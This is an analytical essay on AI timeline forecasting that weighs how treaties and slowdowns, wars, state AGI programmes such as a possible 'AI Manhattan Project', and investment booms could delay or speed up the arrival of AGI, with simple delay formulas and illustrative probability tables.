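AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed account of a deliberate slowdown. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had done nothing. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction".

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the slowdown follows several alarming advances in the late 2020s that convince the American government it is losing control. Washington proposes a joint regime to China, which agrees partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect.

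At first, all new training stops. In the early 2030s, the two governments let companies train better models again, up to a capability limit that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they pause the increases when models are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those models for safety research until around 2040.

The authors try to have China behave as it plausibly would, but they assume that the United States acts wisely. Their scenario therefore specifies what triggers the slowdown, how strong it is and how long it lasts, but not how likely anyone is to impose it. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it was worth recommending the right policy even to an audience that probably won't listen. A 10% chance of a deal that delayed AI by ten years would add one year to the average forecast date and very little to the median.

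The ten years also depend on the deal lasting. The United States and Russia maintained nuclear arms treaties for about three decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The authors think even a well-run complete pause could plausibly collapse within about a decade, which they give as a reason to continue careful progress instead.

If a treaty to slow AI collapses, progress can make up some of the lost time. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the computing power built up during the treaty could set off a much faster burst of progress. Suppose compute and algorithms would each normally improve 2.5-fold a year, and a treaty freezes algorithms for six years while companies keep building data centres. When the treaty ends, the companies have 244 times as much compute, which is worth three years of normal progress, so the treaty has delayed AGI by only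 about three years.

Under Plan A, each country builds its data centres where its rival could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that each side would destroy its own chips if the deal broke down. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who had worked on the project preferred restricting compute while letting algorithms improve slowly, and thought this could produce a delay of 15 to 30 years in many futures. The length of the delay therefore depends on what governments restrict as well as for how long.

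### Building the reaction into a model

A model with an endogenous brake needs a trigger, a probability that someone acts on it, a strength and a duration. It also needs a reaction time. Let k be the fraction of normal speed that remains under the brake, D the brake's length in years, and R the years of normal progress still needed when the brake begins. Then

delay = the smaller of D × (1 − k) and R × (1 ÷ k − 1)

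The first expression applies if the brake ends before AI reaches the milestone, and the second applies if AI reaches it while the brake is still on. R is the time from the trigger to the milestone minus the reaction time. If R is zero or less, the brake comes too late to delay the milestone.

In the eight-level example, the trigger comes 1.5 years before the milestone in the fast world and 3 years before it in the slow one. The table shows the effect of a brake that halves the speed of progress for four years.

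| Reaction time | Delay in the fast world | Delay in the slow world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| One year | 6 months | 2 years |
| Two years | None | 1 year |

If governments act on the trigger half the time and take a year to do so, the average delay is three months in the fast scenario and a year in the slow one.

Forecasters already have rough estimates of how much a trigger raises the chance of action. The Metaculus users described in the last section thought American limits on compute were twice as likely if AI matched human intelligence by 2040, and participants in the 2023 policy workshop thought such limits were three times as likely after a moderate AI catastrophe. Both groups were small, but a modeller could start with their numbers and show how the forecast changes with different ones.

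Brakes on AI progress that take effect quickly probably tend to be shorter. OpenAI stopped training within weeks of an incident, and Abbott halted grid connections less than two months after ordering a review, but these brakes were brief or partial. A treaty could last for years, but preparing the technology to verify Plan A would alone take one or two years. A modeller who samples reaction time and duration independently would therefore include too many brakes that are both quick and long, and would overstate the delay in the futures where AI is moving fastest.

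## Whether forecasts count boosts as carefully as brakes

Governments alarmed by AI progress may respond by funding AI instead of restricting it, especially if they think a rival is ahead. A forecast that includes a political reaction should therefore allow for both. The table shows how the main forecasts treat outside events, and whether each probably gives earlier or later dates than a forecast that considers speedups and slowdowns equally carefully.

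| Forecast | Brakes | Boosts | Probable lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | The question excludes them | Respondents decide | Early |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Five separate factors | Only inside the factor for chips and power | Late |
| Lifland's Automated Coder dates | He moves the dates later, mostly for technical reasons | He names none | Late |
| Compute-driven models | Users can lower spending | Users can raise spending | Either way |
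| METR's trend line | Only the mild ones since 2019 | The investment boom since 2019 | Early |

Part of the pattern arises because forecasters list a war separately, as an event with a name and a start date, while a boom builds up gradually and becomes part of the trend. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* identifies changes in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most credible reasons for a break in current trends. Only the automation of research is clearly a boost, though investor sentiment can change in either direction. Forecasters who extrapolate recent spending have already counted one large boost, so adding another for "strong investment" could count it twice.

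### A model with room for rescues

The clearest demand for equal treatment came from the critic who had questioned the order of the steps in the ten-factor forecast. The critic kept the chance that AGI is on track and the chance that nothing derails it, and added a third estimate, the chance that an extreme event rescues AGI when it would otherwise have missed the deadline:

P(AGI by 2043) = P(on track) × P(not derailed | on track) + P(not on track) × P(rescued | not on track)

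The critic suggested three possible rescues. Countries might race to build AGI as they once raced to build nuclear weapons, an expensive superintelligence might make the missing scientific breakthroughs, or rapid economic growth might greatly increase investment in AI. If each has a 5% chance of rescuing AGI, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Combined with the original forecast's estimates of 1.1% for being on track and 38% for avoiding derailment, this gives AGI an overall chance of about 14%, more than 30 times the original 0.4%. Even if each rescue has only a 1% chance, the overall chance is 3.3%.

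Rescues have such a large effect because almost 99% of futures in this forecast are off track. The five derailments together remove about 0.7 percentage points, so a rescue chance of only 0.7% would cancel all of them. If a forecast instead gave the technology an 80% chance of being on track and a 10% chance of derailment, rescues would have to succeed in 40% of the off-track futures to cancel the derailments.

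The 5% figures look too high to me. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast, only 1.2% of futures succeed at the first four technical steps and fall short only on chips and power. An investment surge that fixed only that shortage could add at most 1.2 percentage points, even if the surge were certain. If it had a 20% chance of happening, the forecast would rise from 0.4% to about 0.65%. The effect might be larger, since more money could also make chips cheaper and algorithms better, but most futures that fall short have several problems at once.

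The critic had seen part of this difficulty. Derailing AGI is much easier than rescuing it, because most futures on track would barely meet the deadline, while many of the others would miss it by decades. The critic replied, correctly, that even very small rescue probabilities would change the answer a lot.

### When a war speeds AI up

Another reader pointed out that a war over Taiwan could also make AGI more likely, which is hard to represent with the ten factors. Sanders asked for the odds that an invasion would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. The reader guessed about 20%, with higher odds if the war started by 2030 and almost none if it started in 2041. Traders on Manifold gave a similar question 18%. When the reader asked for Sanders' own estimate, Sanders instead discussed how suddenly AI might advance.

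The timing of a war matters because a government needs years to turn funding into chips. A war in 2028 could lead to new factories by the mid-2030s, but one in 2041 would destroy supplies that nobody could replace before the deadline.

The 20% is the chance that the effect is positive, and doesn't measure its size. Suppose a severe war has a 40% chance, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate for a world on its way to AGI, and that a helpful war puts one in twenty off-track futures back on track. That would add 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.4 percentage points, which doubles their forecast. The one in twenty is invented, and off-track worlds might have fewer wars, but the example shows that even if war is usually harmful, the chance that it helps can noticeably raise a very small probability.

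*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI much more than China's and could give China a decisive advantage. But China could take the lead without progressing any faster than before, so a change in who leads isn't in itself a boost. The war would still delay the world's first AGI unless it also led someone to spend more or use chips better.

### What a state programme could add

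The most discussed boost is a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China made such a project for AGI its top recommendation. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025, for Epoch AI) estimates that a project combining private companies' chips could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, using about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and running roughly two years ahead of the trend.

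They reach the figure in two ways, one of which is based on spending on past government projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year, and NASA received about 0.8% at the height of Apollo. When they wrote, 0.8% of GDP was about $244 billion a year. They assume that spending stays at that level for three years, that 80% of it goes on hardware, and that chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar each year. A 100-day training run using 40% of the chips' capacity would then perform 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

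The other method forecasts Nvidia's sales and assumes the project gets most of the AI chips in the United States. These would be equivalent to about 27 million Nvidia H100s, enough for about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

Running all these chips in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Large power plants have usually taken about five years to build, but American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. Berg and Ho think the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority for equipment and electricity. They conclude that power would be less of an obstacle than chips.

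A two-year lead in training compute may bring AGI less than two years closer. In the earlier example, compute grows fourfold a year and effective compute tenfold. Two extra years of compute growth would multiply compute by 16, bringing AGI about 1.2 years closer (log 16 ÷ log 10) if algorithms improve at their usual pace. The gain could approach two years if the project's chips also sped up research on algorithms, but a project that used nearly all its chips for one giant training run would have few left for experiments.

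The lead would also disappear if the project stopped growing. Ordinary progress would reach the same training compute around the end of 2029, and a milestone that needed more compute than that would arrive no earlier than it would have without the project. Berg and Ho add that companies usually run a series of smaller tests before a very large training run, and money can't shorten all of them.

Private companies have since supplied much of the money. The four companies' capital spending for 2025 and 2026 is more than $1.1 trillion, compared with $732 billion over three years in Berg and Ho's project. Even though only part of that spending goes to AI, a government can no longer transform the industry just by spending on the scale of the Apollo program.

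It could still combine the companies' chips. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and move scaling forward by about a year. In the tenfold example, this would bring AGI seven or eight months closer if algorithmic progress were unaffected, and about a year closer if it sped up too.

### A boost without a probability

None of the timeline models discussed so far appears to give a state programme its own probability. Cotra used the Manhattan and Apollo projects to set a ceiling on spending, so her model allows for a government-sized budget but doesn't include a government's decision to provide one. Berg and Ho say they aren't predicting a national project.

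Scenario writers have been bolder. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *IV. The Project*, an essay in his Situational Awareness series, predicts that officials in Washington will start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project. In AI 2027, the Chinese government merges the country's AI efforts in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project counted that prediction as a miss in August 2026, saying it probably would have heard if the merger had happened.

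The actual American programme is much smaller. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to 278 projects under the Genesis Mission. Even if they spent it all in one year, it would be about 2% of the annual budget Berg and Ho estimate. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes the mission as a way to use AI for science, involving 15 agencies and the national laboratories. The mission might help AI research indirectly, but it isn't a plan for a giant training run.

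The same website lists a July 2025 order to speed up federal permits for data centres. A forecaster who counts the Texas halt on permits as a brake should count this order as a boost, although it is hard to estimate how many months either would shift the timeline.

A rough probability for a state programme is still better than none, because leaving it out amounts to assuming zero. In the earlier table of adjustments for a milestone three years away, a Taiwan invasion, a slump and a boom together added an average delay of 4.5 months. Suppose there is also a 20% chance, a figure invented for this example, that the government combines the companies' chips early enough to bring the milestone a year closer. This makes the average date 2.4 months earlier and reduces the total delay to about two months.

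### Whether brakes deserve more weight

There are good reasons to expect outside events to delay AI more than they speed it up. A chip factory that took years to build can be destroyed in minutes. In the earlier war example, three years of reduced deliveries set compute growth back by 2.3 years. Moving it forward by 2.3 years would require factories to deliver nearly nine times as many chips as planned over the same period. No government could buy that many, because the factories to make them don't exist.

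Extra spending also achieves less when spending is already high. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) described a Manhattan-scale AGI effort as having 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects and being effectively beyond the private sector's reach. The four largest spenders plan to invest an average of about $180 billion each in 2026. Ten times that average would be about 6% of American GDP, more than seven times Apollo's peak share.

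Spending may not have reached its limit. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* cites military budgets as evidence that governments will pay enormous sums when they see a strategic need. The United States spends roughly 3% of GDP on its armed forces, and the same amount spent on AI would more than double the four companies' investment. But even if factories could meet the demand, doubling compute once would bring AGI only about four to six months closer in the tenfold example.

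These arguments justify giving boosts smaller effects, but not leaving them out. A forecast that includes every plausible brake and no boosts will give dates that are too late on average, however carefully its author estimates each brake. The largest outside influence on AI in the past few years has also been a boost, the investment boom, and newer data on spending and algorithms moved the date in Davidson's model about ten years earlier.

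Rivalry may also make boosts and brakes more likely at the same time. Berg and Ho note that a war over Taiwan could reduce the supply of chips to a national project while giving the government a stronger reason to start one. A forecast that treats the war and the project as independent would miss the futures in which the project offsets some of the war's damage.

### Early deadlines, medians and late deadlines

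A boost and a brake that are equally likely and equally large don't cancel out in every forecast. Suppose a forecaster's dates for AGI follow a bell curve centred on 2040, with a standard deviation of eight years. The table shows what happens if an outside event moves the whole curve three years earlier or later.

| AGI by | No event | Three-year boost | Three-year delay | Average of boost and delay |
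|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 11% | 19% | 5% | 12% |
| 2040 | 50% | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| 2050 | 89% | 95% | 81% | 88% |

The two shifts cancel at the median. For the early deadline, the boost adds more probability than the delay removes, because the forecaster puts more probability just after 2030 than just before it. For the late deadline, the delay has the larger effect.

One critic of the ten-factor forecast agreed that disruptions tend to slow technology down, but thought they also tend to raise tiny probabilities by adding uncertainty. At the growth rate implied by Sanders' guesses, a three-year boost would make AGI by 2043 about 83% more likely, while a three-year delay would make it 45% less likely.

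Ignoring boosts therefore distorts forecasts for earlier dates more than for later ones. If the boost and the delay in the table each have a 20% chance of happening, a forecaster who counts only the delay gives 9.5% for 2030 instead of 11.2%, which is about 15% too low. The forecast is about 6% too low for 2040 and only 1% too low for 2050.

Real forecasts usually have a longer tail of late years than a bell curve, with the most likely year before the median. Equal boosts and delays then move the median slightly later, because less probability lies just after it than just before it. This gives Lifland a small reason to move a median later even if he thinks outside events are as likely to speed AI up as to slow it down. Someone whose project will be useless if AGI arrives within five years has more reason to look for boosts than for delays.
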